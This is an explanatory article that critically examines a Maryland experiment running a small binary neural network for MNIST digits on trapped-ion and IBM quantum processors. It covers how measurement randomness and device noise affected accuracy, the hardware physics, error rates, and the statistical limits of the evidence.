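The researchers also varied *a* and *g* together. The table shows the best result for each design.

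| Design | Best setting | Test error | Images misread out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width parameter only | *a* = 0.316 | 4.72% | 472 |
| Weak measurement only | *g* = 5π/19 | 5.29% | 529 |
| Both | *a* = 0.464, *g* = 9π/19 | 4.63% | 463 |

Barney and colleagues suggest that weak measurement did slightly worse because it doesn't distinguish between neurons with large and small sums, but they add that the difference may not be significant. The combined design misread only nine fewer images than the first design alone. At the combined design's best setting, each neuron had about a 0.17% chance of getting a wrong value from weak measurement, so this happened to less than one neuron per layer on average. Almost all of the combined design's randomness therefore came from *a*.

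The researchers note that weak measurement has the advantage of not completely destroying a superposition at each step. This advantage doesn't apply when *a* is zero, because the neuron qubits are never in a superposition before the gate. It could matter only in the combined design, whose best version used almost full-strength measurements.

### Random training and random inference

The networks with *a* above zero had randomness in both training and inference, and either could have improved the results. To partly separate the two effects, Barney and colleagues tested a network trained at *a* = 0.5, first with *a* set to zero and then with *a* left at 0.5, taking a vote over different numbers of passes in the second test.

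Both tests used the same weights, so any difference came from inference. Voting lowered the error slightly after only a few passes. The error axis of this graph in Barney's dissertation is marked from 5.5% to 6.5%, which suggests a gain of about one percentage point at most.

Bengio and colleagues found the opposite, getting better results when they used noise in training and removed it for testing, as programmers usually do with dropout. Their networks were different, and they adjusted the threshold of the noise-free version before testing it, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

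Comparing the *a* = 0.5 network, tested without randomness, with a network trained at *a* = 0 would show how much random training contributed. That comparison can't be made precisely because the figure for *a* = 0 is missing. Barney and colleagues also don't report training a network at *a* = 0 and adding randomness only for inference, which would have been the most direct test of whether random inference helps an ordinary network.

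Small differences between these networks call for caution. The network trained at *a* = 0.5 seems to have had an error of more than 5% even with voting, while the combined design had an error of 4.63% at *a* = 0.464 with almost no weak measurement. The small difference in *a* is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers may have trained the networks differently, or the error may vary by that much between training runs with different starting weights. They don't report how much it varies.

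### The network for the quantum hardware

For the experiment, Barney trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, again in simulation and with the clipped straight-through estimator. The team published its training and classification code in two online repositories. The preprint does not give the number of training images, the number of training passes through them, or the network's error on the full test set.

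The smaller network should be less prone to overfitting because it has fewer weights per training image. Its 13,216 weights amount to 2.6 per image if Barney again used 5,000 training images, or 0.2 if he used all 60,000. The larger network had 186 per image. Regularization may therefore have had much less to correct in the smaller network, so the improvement in the 2025 simulations is not a reliable guide to how much regularization would help the hardware network.

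Neither the preprint nor Barney's dissertation, which reproduces it, states whether the team trained one set of weights and used it at every *a* or trained a new set for each *a*, as in the 2025 study. Some wording suggests, but doesn't establish, that they used a single set. Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues refer to the landscape of "the trained neural net", and UMD Physics describes the experiment as a search for a benefit from randomness during identification, not training.

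The meaning of the hardware results depends on whether the network used one set of weights for every value of *a* or a new set for each. With one set, any change in accuracy as *a* increases must come from randomness during inference, not from regularization. With a new set for each *a*, some of the change could come from better weights, and an image could switch from wrong to right even if the randomness during inference didn't help.

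The tests at *a* = 0 avoid this uncertainty because they don't depend on how the team trained the networks for other values of *a*. In these tests, the real machines sometimes read the difficult image correctly with the same weights that always failed in simulation, so random changes during inference can be enough to correct the error.

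## How the ion trap and the IBM processors ran the network

Trapped ions and superconducting circuits rotate and measure qubits by different physical means. In the example neuron from the earlier table, the qubit must turn 54 degrees from state 0 when *a* = 0.5, and a perfect machine then gives +1 in 79% of passes.

### The ytterbium ion as a qubit

In the Maryland trap, each qubit is an atom of ytterbium-171 that has lost one electron. Its charge lets electric fields hold it in a vacuum. A linear Paul trap uses fields that oscillate at radio frequency to push the ion back towards a central line, and constant fields to stop it from leaving at either end. Constant fields alone would always leave some direction in which the ion could escape. Several ions in the trap repel each other and settle in a row along the central line.

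The two qubit states are hyperfine levels, which differ in how the spin of the outermost electron lines up with the spin of the nucleus. In state 0 the two spins cancel, and the total angular momentum, *F*, is 0. In state 1 they add up to *F* = 1. Three levels have *F* = 1, and the experiment uses the one whose energy depends least on stray magnetic fields.

*The phase diagram of quantum chromodynamics in one dimension* (Than, Atas and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory's ion machine in more detail than the neural-network preprint does. Liu, Green and Linke worked on both experiments. The energy gap between the two qubit states corresponds to a microwave frequency of about 12.643 GHz. Before each run, a laser puts the ion into state 0 by optical pumping. The light repeatedly excites an ion in state 1 until it falls into state 0, where the light no longer affects it. This takes 5 microseconds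 and works more than 99.5% of the time.

### Reading the ion by its light

The experimenters measure the qubit by shining a laser that excites the ion only if it is in state 1. An ion in state 1 glows because it repeatedly absorbs and re-emits light, while an ion in state 0 stays dark. In the network, a glowing ion means −1 and a dark one means +1.

In *Machine learning assisted readout of trapped-ion qubits*, Seif, Landsman, Linke and colleagues (2018) measured this faint glow on an ion trap at JQI. In 150 microseconds, their detector counted about nine photons on average from an ion in state 1 and almost none from an ion in state 0. A simple threshold on the count identified state 0 correctly 99.6% of the time and state 1 99.4% of the time.

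Most of the remaining errors occur because the detection laser occasionally switches a glowing ion to the dark state before the detector has counted enough photons, or a dark ion to the glowing state.

With those error rates, the chance of reading −1 for the example neuron rises only from 20.6% to 20.8%, because errors in the two directions partly cancel. A neuron that should always be +1 would give −1 in 0.4% of passes. Readout errors therefore matter most for neurons that should give the same value every time.

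### Microwaves: one ion at a time

The Maryland team controlled its ions in two ways. In the microwave version, the trap held a single ion, and microwaves at the qubit's frequency rotated the qubit. At a fixed strength, a longer pulse turns the qubit further, and the example's 54-degree rotation takes 30% as long as a half turn.

The phase of the microwaves, meaning the timing of their peaks and troughs, sets the axis of the rotation. *Measuring and Suppressing Error Correlations in Quantum Circuits* (2017) describes this kind of control in another experiment, where a signal generator supplied the microwaves for a single ytterbium-171 ion and adjusted their phase. Shifting the phase by half a cycle reverses the rotation, so the same equipment can produce the negative angles in the network's formula.

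According to Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues, microwaves control the qubit more accurately than lasers because the rotation doesn't depend on how the ion is moving in the trap. They give no error rate for their own microwave gates, but Brown and Wineland (2011), in *Single-qubit-gate error below 10^-4 in a trapped ion*, report an error of 0.002% per microwave gate for a beryllium ion at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. At that rate, about one in a thousand network passes with 48 rotations would contain a gate error.

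The drawback is that ordinary microwaves would rotate every ion in a row at once, because their wavelength at 12.6 GHz is about 2.4 centimetres and neighbouring ions are only micrometres apart. This doesn't matter with a single ion.

### Lasers: two ions out of three

In the laser version, the trap held three ions, and the team used the left and right ones. The preprint doesn't explain why the team left out the middle ion. Than and colleagues held seven ions in the trap for a four-qubit experiment, partly because this lined up the ions better with the laser beams, and the neural-network team may have had a similar reason.

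The team split the light from a pulsed 355-nanometre laser into two beams. One covered the whole row of ions, and the team divided the other into narrow beams that each hit one ion. Together, the two beams drive a Raman transition, in which the ion absorbs light from one beam and emits it into the other. The difference in frequency between the beams supplies the energy the qubit needs to change state. A qubit rotates only when both beams hit its ion, so the team could control each ion separately.

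Lasers can also entangle the ions. The ions repel each other, so pushing one moves the others, and the row vibrates as a whole. In a Mølmer–Sørensen gate, each of the two chosen ions receives light at two frequencies, tuned close to a vibration they share. The light pushes each ion in a direction that depends on its qubit state, which entangles the qubits with the vibration. By the end of the gate, the vibration has returned to its starting state, and the two qubits are entangled only with each other.

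The two ions don't have to be neighbours. *Realizing two-qubit gates through mode engineering on a trapped-ion quantum computer* (2022) describes a similar arrangement of three ytterbium ions, in which the experimenters entangled the first ion with the second and also with the third.

The Maryland team needed entangling gates only to add noise, which they did by following a gate with its inverse. *Error mitigation, optimization, and extrapolation on a trapped ion testbed* (2023) describes making the inverse on another ytterbium machine by shifting the phase of the signal for one of the two ions by half a cycle, which reverses the interaction.

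With two ions, the detector can also register light from one as light from the other. Seif and colleagues reduced this problem with an ordinary neural network that inferred the qubits' states from the pattern of photon counts. In a three-qubit test, it made about 30% fewer errors than a fixed threshold.

### IBM's superconducting circuits

IBM's qubits are transmons, small electrical circuits on a chip. A transmon contains a capacitor and a Josephson junction, a thin insulating barrier that a superconducting current can cross. The circuit can hold only certain amounts of energy, and the two lowest levels serve as 0 and 1. The junction makes the gaps between levels unequal, so a microwave pulse tuned to the first gap moves the circuit between 0 and 1 without pushing it to a third level. A refrigerator keeps the chip close to absolute zero, because heat would otherwise excite the circuits at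 random.

IBM's processors rotate a qubit with microwave pulses, as in the microwave version of the ion trap. But software usually builds a rotation such as the example's 54 degrees from two quarter-turn pulses and sets the angle through the phase between them. Each transmon has its own control signal, so the machine can rotate many qubits at once.

To read a transmon qubit, the machine sends a microwave signal through a resonator, a second circuit connected to the qubit. The qubit's state slightly changes the resonator's frequency, which shifts the phase of the returning signal. If the qubit loses its energy during the measurement, the machine can read a 1 as a 0, giving the network +1 instead of −1.

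The team used IBM's Eagle and Heron processors, which each have more than 100 qubits. The qubits sit on the corners and edges of a grid of hexagons, and each connects to at most three neighbours. This layout doesn't affect the basic network, whose qubits don't interact, but it limits which pairs of qubits a two-qubit gate can act on. Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues describe the two-qubit gates as cross-resonance gates, in which the machine drives one qubit at its neighbour's frequency.

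The team used the IBM processors over the cloud. The preprint doesn't specify which individual processors or qubits ran the circuits, or which results came from Eagle and which from Heron.

### How many steps a pass takes

One pass of an image takes 48 rotations and 48 measurements, so ten passes take 480 of each. Running all 55 test images ten times at one value of *a* takes 26,400 of each.

A processor with 16 qubits can run a whole layer at once, so a pass needs three rounds, compared with 48 for a single ion. If each measurement takes 150 microseconds, as in the 2018 study, the single ion's 48 measurements take about 7 milliseconds. Preparing and rotating the ion and exchanging data with the ordinary computer add to this. Two ions working side by side could finish in 24 rounds, but the preprint doesn't describe how the team divided the neurons between them.

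### How results passed from layer to layer

The ordinary computer needs the results of one layer before it can set the angles for the next. The abstract of the journal version says the rotations were "conditioned on measurement outcomes from previous layers". Neither the abstract nor the preprint explains how the team did this.

The machine could either pause within a single run while the computer calculates the next angles, or the team could run each layer as a separate circuit, collect the results, and send a new circuit for the next layer.

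The preprint suggests that the experiment used separate circuits and did not rely on measurements within a running circuit. Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues write that a more demanding benchmark would have to add entanglement and mid-circuit measurement, which means measuring some qubits while a computation continues on the others. They also call mid-circuit measurement and feedback the main obstacle to building more complex versions of the network.

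For the basic network, the two methods should give the same probabilities on a perfect machine. The team measures every qubit in every layer, so no superposition has to be preserved between layers. The next layer needs only the 16 results, which the ordinary computer can store indefinitely. This makes it practical to use a processor over the internet.

Using separate circuits would still have been laborious on IBM's machines. All ten passes of an image use the same angles in the first layer, so one circuit run ten times is enough. Those runs can give ten different sets of results, each requiring its own circuit in the second layer, and the third layer can also need ten. One image could need up to 21 circuits, and the 55 images up to 1,155 for each value of *a*.

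Measuring only some of the qubits is especially hard on ion machines, because light from a glowing ion can disturb its neighbours. In *In-situ mid-circuit qubit measurement and reset*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2025) used extra energy levels that the measurement light doesn't affect to protect one ytterbium ion while they measured another. The protected qubit still had an error of about 2%, which they expect quieter lasers could reduce to less than 0.1%. The Maryland network avoids the problem because it measures all its qubits.

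### Whether the team reset the qubits

The preprint doesn't mention resets. Its angle formula for the later layers includes each qubit's previous result, which suggests a circuit without resets. But if the team ran each layer separately, the qubits would normally have started each layer in state 0, and the computer would have had to use the first-layer formula or flip the relevant qubits first.

Using the wrong formula would reverse the odds. If the example neuron's qubit had previously given −1, the formula would give a turn of −126 degrees. That turn, applied to a qubit that had gone back to 0, would produce +1 in only 21% of passes instead of 79%.

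The ions probably had to be reset in some way. An ion that glows during a measurement keeps moving among the three levels with *F* = 1, only one of which is the qubit's state 1. It can easily end up in one of the other two, where the next rotation wouldn't work as intended. Optical pumping returns the ion to state 0.

Resets also limit how far a readout error spreads. Suppose a qubit is in state 1 but the machine reads it as 0. With or without a reset, the next layer receives +1 instead of −1. Without a reset, the computer would also choose the qubit's next angle as if it were in state 0, which would reverse the odds for that qubit's next neuron. With a reset, the error affects the next layer only through the weighted sums.

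### Error rates of the two kinds of machine

The preprint gives no error rates for the hardware. Other papers give figures for the Maryland ion machines, though not for the days the network ran. The 2021 figures in the table are from *Cross-Platform Comparison of Arbitrary Quantum Computations* (2021), which covers a Maryland machine with up to nine ytterbium qubits. The 2025 figures are from a paper by Than and colleagues, in a version dated November, a few months after the neural-network preprint. For comparison, *Quantum simulation of field-tunable spin spectroscopy of the quantum magnet Cs2CoCl4* (2026) reports the performance of Forte Enterprise, a commercial ytterbium machine from IonQ. All the gate figures are for gates driven by lasers.

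| Ion machine | Error per single-qubit gate | Error per two-qubit gate | Readout error for one qubit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 2018 | no figure | no figure | 0.5% |
| Maryland, 2021 | 0.5% | 1% to 2% | no figure |
| Maryland, November 2025 | below 0.1% | below 2% | below 1% |
| IonQ Forte Enterprise, October 2026 | about 0.02% | 0.83% | no figure |

Readout is the main source of error for the basic network on the ion machine. With an error rate of 0.5% per measurement, about 21% of passes would contain at least one misread neuron. If each rotation had an error rate of 0.1%, about 5% of passes would contain a gate error.

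Physicists can often correct for readout errors afterwards. *Experimental Measurement of Out-of-Time-Ordered Correlators at Finite Temperature* (2021) reports preparation and readout errors of about 1% on an ytterbium machine, which the experimenters removed from averages over several thousand runs. The same correction wouldn't work for a pass of the neural network, because each individual result goes directly into the next layer's weighted sums, and an average doesn't identify which results were wrong.

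A similar table for IBM would need more information than the preprint provides. Error rates differ between qubits on the same chip and change whenever IBM recalibrates it, so a typical figure for Eagle or Heron might not apply to the qubits the team used. Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues say only that superconducting machines have relatively high measurement errors, citing a 2022 conference paper. Even small differences in readout error matter because each pass involves many measurements. With an error of 1%, about 38% of passes would contain a misread neuron, compared with about 62% at an error of 2%.

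### Which machine ran which test

| Test | Images | IBM | Ion trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing *a* over a sample | 55 random test images | Yes | No |
| Changing *a* for one image | Borderline image 6929 | Yes | Yes, with microwaves |
| Adding single-qubit gate pairs | One borderline, one clear | Yes | Yes, type of control not stated |
| Adding two-qubit gate pairs | One borderline | Yes | Yes, with lasers |

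The team also simulated the tests in the first two rows. It ran the 55-image test only in simulation and on IBM's processors because of "resource constraints". The ion trap was therefore tested only on images the team selected, so it has no accuracy figure for a random sample of digits.

UMD Physics counts the microwave-controlled ions, the laser-controlled ions and IBM's processors as three systems, and says a limited amount of measurement randomness helped on all of them. The preprint supports this for IBM's processors and the microwave-controlled ion, but doesn't identify any test in which the team varied *a* on the laser-controlled ions.

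## How accuracy changed as measurement randomness increased

The team varied the width parameter in two tests. One measured accuracy over a random sample of digits, and the other used a single difficult digit and a wider range of settings.

### A random sample of 55 digits

Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues picked 55 images at random from the MNIST test set. At each value of *a*, they ran every image ten times and took the most common answer. They did this both on IBM's processors and by simulating the circuits on an ordinary computer. The graph of the results in Barney's dissertation has labels at *a* = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which are presumably the widths they tested.

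The network was most accurate near *a* = 0.5, where it classified more images correctly than at *a* = 0. Its accuracy fell as randomness increased further. The team says the results broadly agree with the 2025 simulations, in which a moderate width also gave the lowest error.

The preprint gives the accuracy rates only as points on a graph, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The graph's vertical axis runs from 70% to 100%. If all the points lie within that range, the network classified between 39 and 55 of the images correctly at every setting, and no two settings differed by more than 16 images.

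The position of the peak is also approximate. The graph has no labels between 0.2 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the best width could be anywhere from just above 0.2 to just below 1. The best width in the 2025 simulations was 0.316, but that network had different weights, so its result can't be used to narrow the range.

### The uncertainty in a small sample

With 55 images, one image changes the validation rate by 1.8 percentage points. The rate also depends on which images happen to be in the sample. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with the standard error, the typical distance between the rate in a random sample and the rate over all possible images:

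standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of images. For an accuracy of 80% on 55 images, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points. The range within about two standard errors of that accuracy is 69% to 91%. Ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate in roughly 95% of such samples.

As an invented example, suppose the network read 44 of 55 images correctly (80%) at *a* = 0 and 49 (89%) at *a* = 0.5. If the two rates came from separate samples of 55 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so this 9-point gap could easily be due to chance.

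But the team ran the same images at each width, which allows a better comparison. Only the images that the network reads correctly at one width and misreads at the other help to show which width is better. If randomness made no difference, each of those images would be equally likely to change from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The table shows two ways the number of correct images could rise from 44 to 49.

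| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at both settings | 44 | 39 |
| Gained (wrong at *a* = 0, right at *a* = 0.5) | 5 | 10 |
| Lost (right at *a* = 0, wrong at *a* = 0.5) | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong at both settings | 6 | 1 |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven if randomness made no difference | 6% | 30% |

Both cases have the same two validation rates, but case A is much stronger evidence that randomness helps. Researchers often use 5% as the threshold for a significant result, and case A just misses it. Gaining six images and losing none would meet it, with a chance of about 3%. This comparison of paired results is called McNemar's test.

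Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues attribute the improvement to borderline images, which the *a* = 0 network misclassifies and the simulated network with some randomness classifies correctly. The overall change in accuracy also depends on how many images the *a* = 0 network classifies correctly but the network with randomness misclassifies. The team doesn't mention finding any images of this second kind, and the preprint doesn't give the number of either.

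A small real improvement would be hard to detect in a sample of 55 images. If randomness corrected the classifications of 7% of all images and made another 3% wrong, accuracy would rise by 4 points, about as much as the 2025 simulations could have shown. In this sample, about four images would change from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. The team would have needed nearly 500 images for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level.

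Also, if the team tested six widths above zero, chance alone would probably put the highest of the six rates above the rate at *a* = 0, even if measurement randomness had no effect on average. This is less of a concern here because the earlier simulations had already predicted a peak at a moderate width.

The 55-image result is therefore consistent with a benefit from randomness but doesn't establish one. The team claims more, writing that the test "explicitly verifies" that quantum uncertainty can play a role similar to the noise programmers add during training. But the test didn't compare training methods, and the sample was too small to verify even a modest gain in accuracy.

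### A larger test was possible in simulation

Limited resources kept the ion trap out of this test and probably also reduced the number of images run on IBM's processors. If the team ran the layers as separate circuits, testing all 10,000 images could take up to 210,000 circuits for each value of *a*.

A laptop could have simulated the network on the whole test set in seconds. Ten passes of 10,000 images through a network with 13,216 weights take about 1.3 billion multiplications. Using the whole test set would have reduced the standard error from 5.4 percentage points to 0.4 at an accuracy of 80%. The preprint doesn't report such a simulation for the 16-neuron network. A simulation would have shown whether the intended randomness improves this network's accuracy, and the team could then have used the quantum computers to check that real qubits behave in the same way.

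### Differences between IBM's processors and the simulation

At widths below 0.5, the network was slightly more accurate on IBM's processors than in the simulation. The team says the difference is within the error bars but "can only be attributed to physical noise".

At *a* = 0, only a hardware error can change the answer. When *a* is above zero, the answers also vary in the simulation. Even on perfect machines, two ten-pass votes on a borderline image can produce different digits, so a small difference could be due to chance.

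Even at *a* = 0, the sample of 55 images is too small to show that hardware errors improve accuracy in general. The errors could have corrected the classification of a few of these images and might cause just as many misclassifications in another sample.

### One difficult image at many widths

For the second test, the team ran one borderline image, number 6929, in simulation, on IBM's processors and on the microwave-controlled ion, using a range of widths up to 5 on the dissertation's graph. The validation rate here is the share of individual passes that gave the right digit, without a vote.

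When the measurement randomness, *a*, was zero, device noise produced some correct answers, about 10% on the trapped-ion computer and up to 50% on IBM's processors. As *a* increased, accuracy rose steeply to nearly 100% on the trapped-ion computer and about 90% on IBM's processors. On both types of machine, it peaked slightly near *a* = 0.5, then leveled off and eventually declined. The team expects accuracy to approach 10%, the result of pure guessing, when *a* is very large.

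The decline is gradual because neurons with large weighted sums are the last to become random. Even at *a* = 5, a neuron with a sum of 2 follows the sign rule in 79% of passes.

The preprint doesn't give the number of passes at each width, so the precision of these rates is unclear. For a true rate of 90%, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points with 10 passes, 3 points with 100 and about 1 point with 1,000. With only a few passes, the slight peak at 0.5 and the gap between the two machines could both be due to chance. The rise on the trapped-ion machine, from about 10% to nearly 100%, is too large to be due to chance unless the number of passes was very small.

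If repeated passes were put to a majority vote, the difference between the machines' best accuracies would almost disappear. When each pass is right 90% of the time, more than half of ten passes will be right 99.8% of the time.

### How random values can correct a wrong answer

Adding randomness can turn an answer that is always wrong into one that is nearly always right, possibly because the sign rule discards how far each weighted sum is from zero. If several neurons have sums close to zero, their signs may combine to give the wrong digit, even though a tiny change in the image would have reversed any of those signs.

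At *a* = 0.5, a neuron with a sum of 0.01 outputs +1 in only about 52% of passes. If six neurons in a layer had sums that small, the exact combination the sign rule produces would occur in about 2% of passes. If that were the only combination that led to the wrong digit, the network would be right in the other 98%. Over many passes, the effects of the near-random neurons would cancel out, and the neurons with large sums would determine the answer.

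This explanation assumes that the team used the same weights at every width, which the preprint doesn't confirm. The team could test this by keeping the weights from *a* = 0.5 and setting *a* to zero during inference. If the network still classified image 6929 correctly, the correct result would be due to better weights rather than randomness during inference. Barney and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a larger network in 2025, but the preprint doesn't report one for this image.

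### The effect of choosing a difficult image

Image 6929 can't show whether randomness improves accuracy overall, because the team chose it for its response to randomness. The simulated network misclassified it in every pass at *a* = 0, so its accuracy on the image could only stay at zero or rise. The team also required the network to classify it correctly at some width above zero, which guaranteed a rise in the simulation.

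Suppose randomness corrected the network's errors on 500 test images but introduced errors on 500 others. Overall accuracy wouldn't change, but the team could still plot a steep rise in accuracy by choosing any of the corrected images. Choosing one of the other 500 would make randomness seem harmful.

The size of the rise may also be unusual. Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues call the image "representative", but they don't say how many borderline images they found or how they picked this one. An image can count as borderline if the correct digit wins the vote by a small margin, so other borderline images may never get close to 100%.

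The single-image test is better evidence about the hardware. The team knew from simulation that the rate should rise, and it did on two very different machines. This suggests that both could produce the intended randomness well enough to change the network's answer as expected.

UMD Physics's statement that performance improved "on all the platforms" therefore rests on uneven evidence. The evidence is the small random sample and image 6929 for IBM's processors, but only image 6929 for the microwave-controlled ion. The dissertation's graph legends list the laser-controlled ions only at *a* = 0. UMD Physics explains that the team chose image 6929 because the network misclassified it without randomness, but it doesn't mention that this choice makes an improvement much more likely.

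The journal version's abstract says moderate values of *a* "improve classification performance" and doesn't distinguish between the random sample and the chosen image.

### Comparison with ordinary networks

Ordinary networks are far more accurate on MNIST. An and colleagues' combined networks misclassified nine of the 10,000 test images, so they would have about a 95% chance of classifying all 55 images in a random sample correctly. Even a simple layered network with a 1.1% error rate would misclassify fewer than one image in 55 on average.

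The Maryland network's accuracy on the full test set is unknown, and 55 images are too few to estimate it well. The graph's axis starts at 70%, which suggests that the network misclassified several images at some settings. At 80% accuracy, it would misclassify 11 of the 55. The much larger network in the 2025 simulations misclassified 4.72% of the test images at its best, or two to three in 55.

The small size of the hardware network probably explains much of the gap. Its first hidden layer reduces 784 pixel values to 16 values of +1 or −1, and the later layers receive only those 16 values. At *a* = 0, two images that produce the same 16 values always get the same answer, even if one is a 4 and the other a 9.

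The team compared its network with the same network at *a* = 0, which isolates the effect of randomness. But ordinary neurons aren't limited to two values. A network of the same size could give each neuron its average value from the Maryland design, sin(πφ<sub>a</sub>/2), which would preserve information about how close the weighted sum was to zero. It would need one pass instead of ten, and no randomness. Neither the preprint nor the 2025 study tested such a network, so it isn't known whether measurement randomness offers any benefit over ordinary neurons with a continuous range of values.

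## What the machines' own errors did to the answers

With the width parameter at zero, a perfect machine would give the same wrong digit for image 6929 every time. The trapped-ion machine classified the image correctly in 10% of passes, and IBM's processors did so in up to 50%. Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues attribute the correct answers to device noise.

Small rotation errors do little harm at *a* = 0, where every rotation is either zero or a half turn. A half turn that goes 9 degrees too far gives the wrong result only 0.6% of the time. The team mainly suspects measurement errors.

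### How often a pass contains an error

The table shows how often errors would occur in a pass of 48 measurements if every neuron had the same chance of getting the wrong value and the errors were independent.

| Chance of an error per neuron | Passes with at least one error | Passes with exactly one | Passes with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 21.4% | 19.0% | 2.4% |
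| 1% | 38.3% | 29.9% | 8.3% |
| 3% | 76.8% | 34.4% | 42.4% |

At *a* = 0, the network reads image 6929 correctly only if the machine makes an error. If the reported rates are accurate, at least 10% of the ion machine's passes contained an error, as did at least 50% of the passes in IBM's best result. That implies an error rate of at least 0.2% per neuron on the ion machine and 1.4% on IBM's. The real rates were probably higher, since some errors would have left the answer unchanged or produced a different wrong digit.

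Suppose that flipping any one of 21 particular neurons would correct the digit. With an error rate of 0.5% per neuron, about the readout error of an ion trap at JQI in 2018, at least one of the 21 would flip in 10% of passes. An error rate of about 3.2% on IBM's processors would raise the success rate to 50%. The two results are therefore compatible, but in this illustration nearly half of the hidden neurons have to be that sensitive. Because the number of passes is unknown, the ion machine's 10% could be a single right answer out of ten.

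In a circuit without resets, misreading a qubit also spoils its next rotation. At *a* = 0, that rotation leaves the qubit in the opposite state to the one the sign rule requires. If the detector then reads the qubit correctly, the error doesn't affect later rotations, because the computer has an accurate record of the qubit's state. The same is true of a faulty rotation followed by a correct reading. Misreadings in the third layer don't spoil any rotations, because none follow them. With a 1% misreading rate, the average number of neurons that break the sign rule rises from 0.48 to 0.80 per pass.

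### The explanation of two nearby minima

Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues suggest that the trained network's energy landscape has two neighbouring valleys for image 6929, one for the wrong digit and one for the right digit. A perfect machine always ends up in the wrong valley, but an error can move it to the other. They assume that a clear image has a single deep valley that small disturbances don't affect.

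This is a different landscape from the one in the account of training, where each position was a set of weights. Here the weights are fixed, and each position is a pattern of +1s and −1s in the hidden neurons. The idea comes from Barney, Winer and Galitski (2024), in *Neural Networks as Spin Models*, who treated neurons as tiny magnets, or spins, that point up or down. The weights become the forces between the spins. The energy of a pattern is:

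energy = −(sum over all connections of weight × value at one end × value at the other)

In the earlier example, a neuron had a weighted sum of −0.4. Its connections to the previous layer contribute −0.4 to the energy if the neuron's value is −1 and +0.4 if it is +1. The sign rule gives the neuron the value with the lower energy. Breaking the rule raises the energy by twice the size of the weighted sum, so the two values have almost the same energy when the sum is close to zero.

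The analogy is limited because each spin in a real magnet responds to all its neighbours, while a neuron in this network responds only to the layer before it. The pattern that a pass produces may not be a true minimum of the total energy, because flipping a neuron could raise the energy of its incoming connections but lower the energy of its outgoing ones by more.

Device noise also differs from heat, which usually moves a physical system between valleys. Heat makes a flip less likely the more energy it requires. A detector misreads a neuron with a large weighted sum as often as one with a small sum, so its errors don't depend on the energy landscape. Measurement randomness is closer to heat in this respect, since it affects only neurons whose sums are within *a* of zero.

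Barney, Winer and Galitski studied how the whole landscape changed during training, in networks with 512 neurons per layer. Before training, the model behaved like a spin glass, with many separate valleys. Training soon replaced this with a more ordered state that survived at higher and higher temperatures. Their results make the Maryland explanation reasonable but don't test it, because they weren't looking for two valleys belonging to a single image. The more cautious wording in the journal version by Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues therefore fits the evidence better than the preprint's.

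One direct test would be to check which digits the failed passes gave. If there are only two valleys, nearly every failed pass on image 6929 should give the same wrong digit as the simulation. If the errors simply scramble the network, the failed passes should be spread over several digits. The preprint reports the share of correct passes but not the digits that the failed ones gave.

An ordinary computer could also flip each of the 48 hidden values in turn, then each of the 1,128 possible pairs, and record the resulting digit. This would show how many errors lead to the right answer and whether clear images are more stable. The team could then use the machines' measured error rates to predict the results instead of explaining them afterwards.

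The hardware runs should already contain much of the necessary data. At *a* = 0, the results from the previous layer determine what value each neuron should have. Comparing those values with the measurements would identify every neuron that broke the sign rule and show which violations corrected the digit.

### Adding single-qubit gate pairs

To study device noise more systematically, the team increased it by inserting pairs of gates after each layer. They tested a borderline image and a clear image, with *a* set to 0 and to 0.5.

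On the ion machine at *a* = 0, accuracy jumped at around 20 added gate pairs for the borderline image but did not improve notably for the clear one. At *a* = 0.5, the added gates made little difference. On IBM's processors, accuracy on the borderline image never improved and fell almost steadily as pairs were added. The team suggests that IBM's measurement errors were already at or above the useful level.

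The ion machine's results are plausible given its likely error rates. Twenty pairs add 40 gates for each neuron, or 1,920 over a full pass. If each gate had a 0.1% chance of flipping the neuron's value, which is typical of ordinary gates, about 85% of passes would contain at least one flip, and the effect could be large. With the very best gates, at the 0.002% error rate that Brown and Wineland achieved using microwaves, fewer than 4% of passes would contain a flip, too few for a large effect.

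A perfect machine already reads a clear image correctly in every pass, so the clear image had little or no room to improve. Its failure to improve is therefore weak evidence for the two-valley explanation, though Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues count it as further support. The amount of noise needed to lower the clear image's accuracy is more informative. If that accuracy stays near 100% at 20 pairs while the borderline image's accuracy changes sharply, the two images differ in the way the team proposes. The team also observed that clear images were not sensitive to device noise at *a* = 0, which is better evidence, although the preprint doesn't give the number of clear images tested.

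The borderline image has the opposite bias, because its accuracy can only rise. Even errors that scrambled the network completely would produce the right digit about 10% of the time by chance. Accuracy well above 10% indicates that the errors favour the right digit.

A gate pair also doesn't reproduce all the errors of the original circuit. If every pulse is 1% too strong, a half turn moves the qubit by 181.8 degrees and its inverse moves it back by the same amount, so the errors cancel. The pairs mainly add errors that vary from one gate to the next and errors that build up over time. On a superconducting processor, the pairs give a qubit in state 1 more time to lose energy and fall to state 0, which would turn −1 into +1 more often than the reverse.

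### Adding two-qubit gate pairs

In the last test, the team inserted pairs of two-qubit gates and ran a borderline image at *a* = 0. On the laser-controlled ions, one pair raised accuracy to more than 40%, but it fell to 10% with five pairs.

In a perfect machine, the first gate of each pair entangles two qubits and the second disentangles them. If the second gate doesn't fully reverse the first, some entanglement remains. With Mølmer–Sørensen gates, two qubits that both started in state 0 then have a small chance of both being found in state 1, which flips two neurons together. The gates can also disturb qubits they aren't meant to affect, an error called crosstalk.

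It makes sense that one pair of two-qubit gates had a noticeable effect while the single-qubit test needed about 20 pairs. At the upper limits Than and colleagues give for the Maryland machine's gate errors, one pair of two-qubit gates at 2% per gate adds up to about 4%, as do 20 pairs of single-qubit gates at 0.1% per gate.

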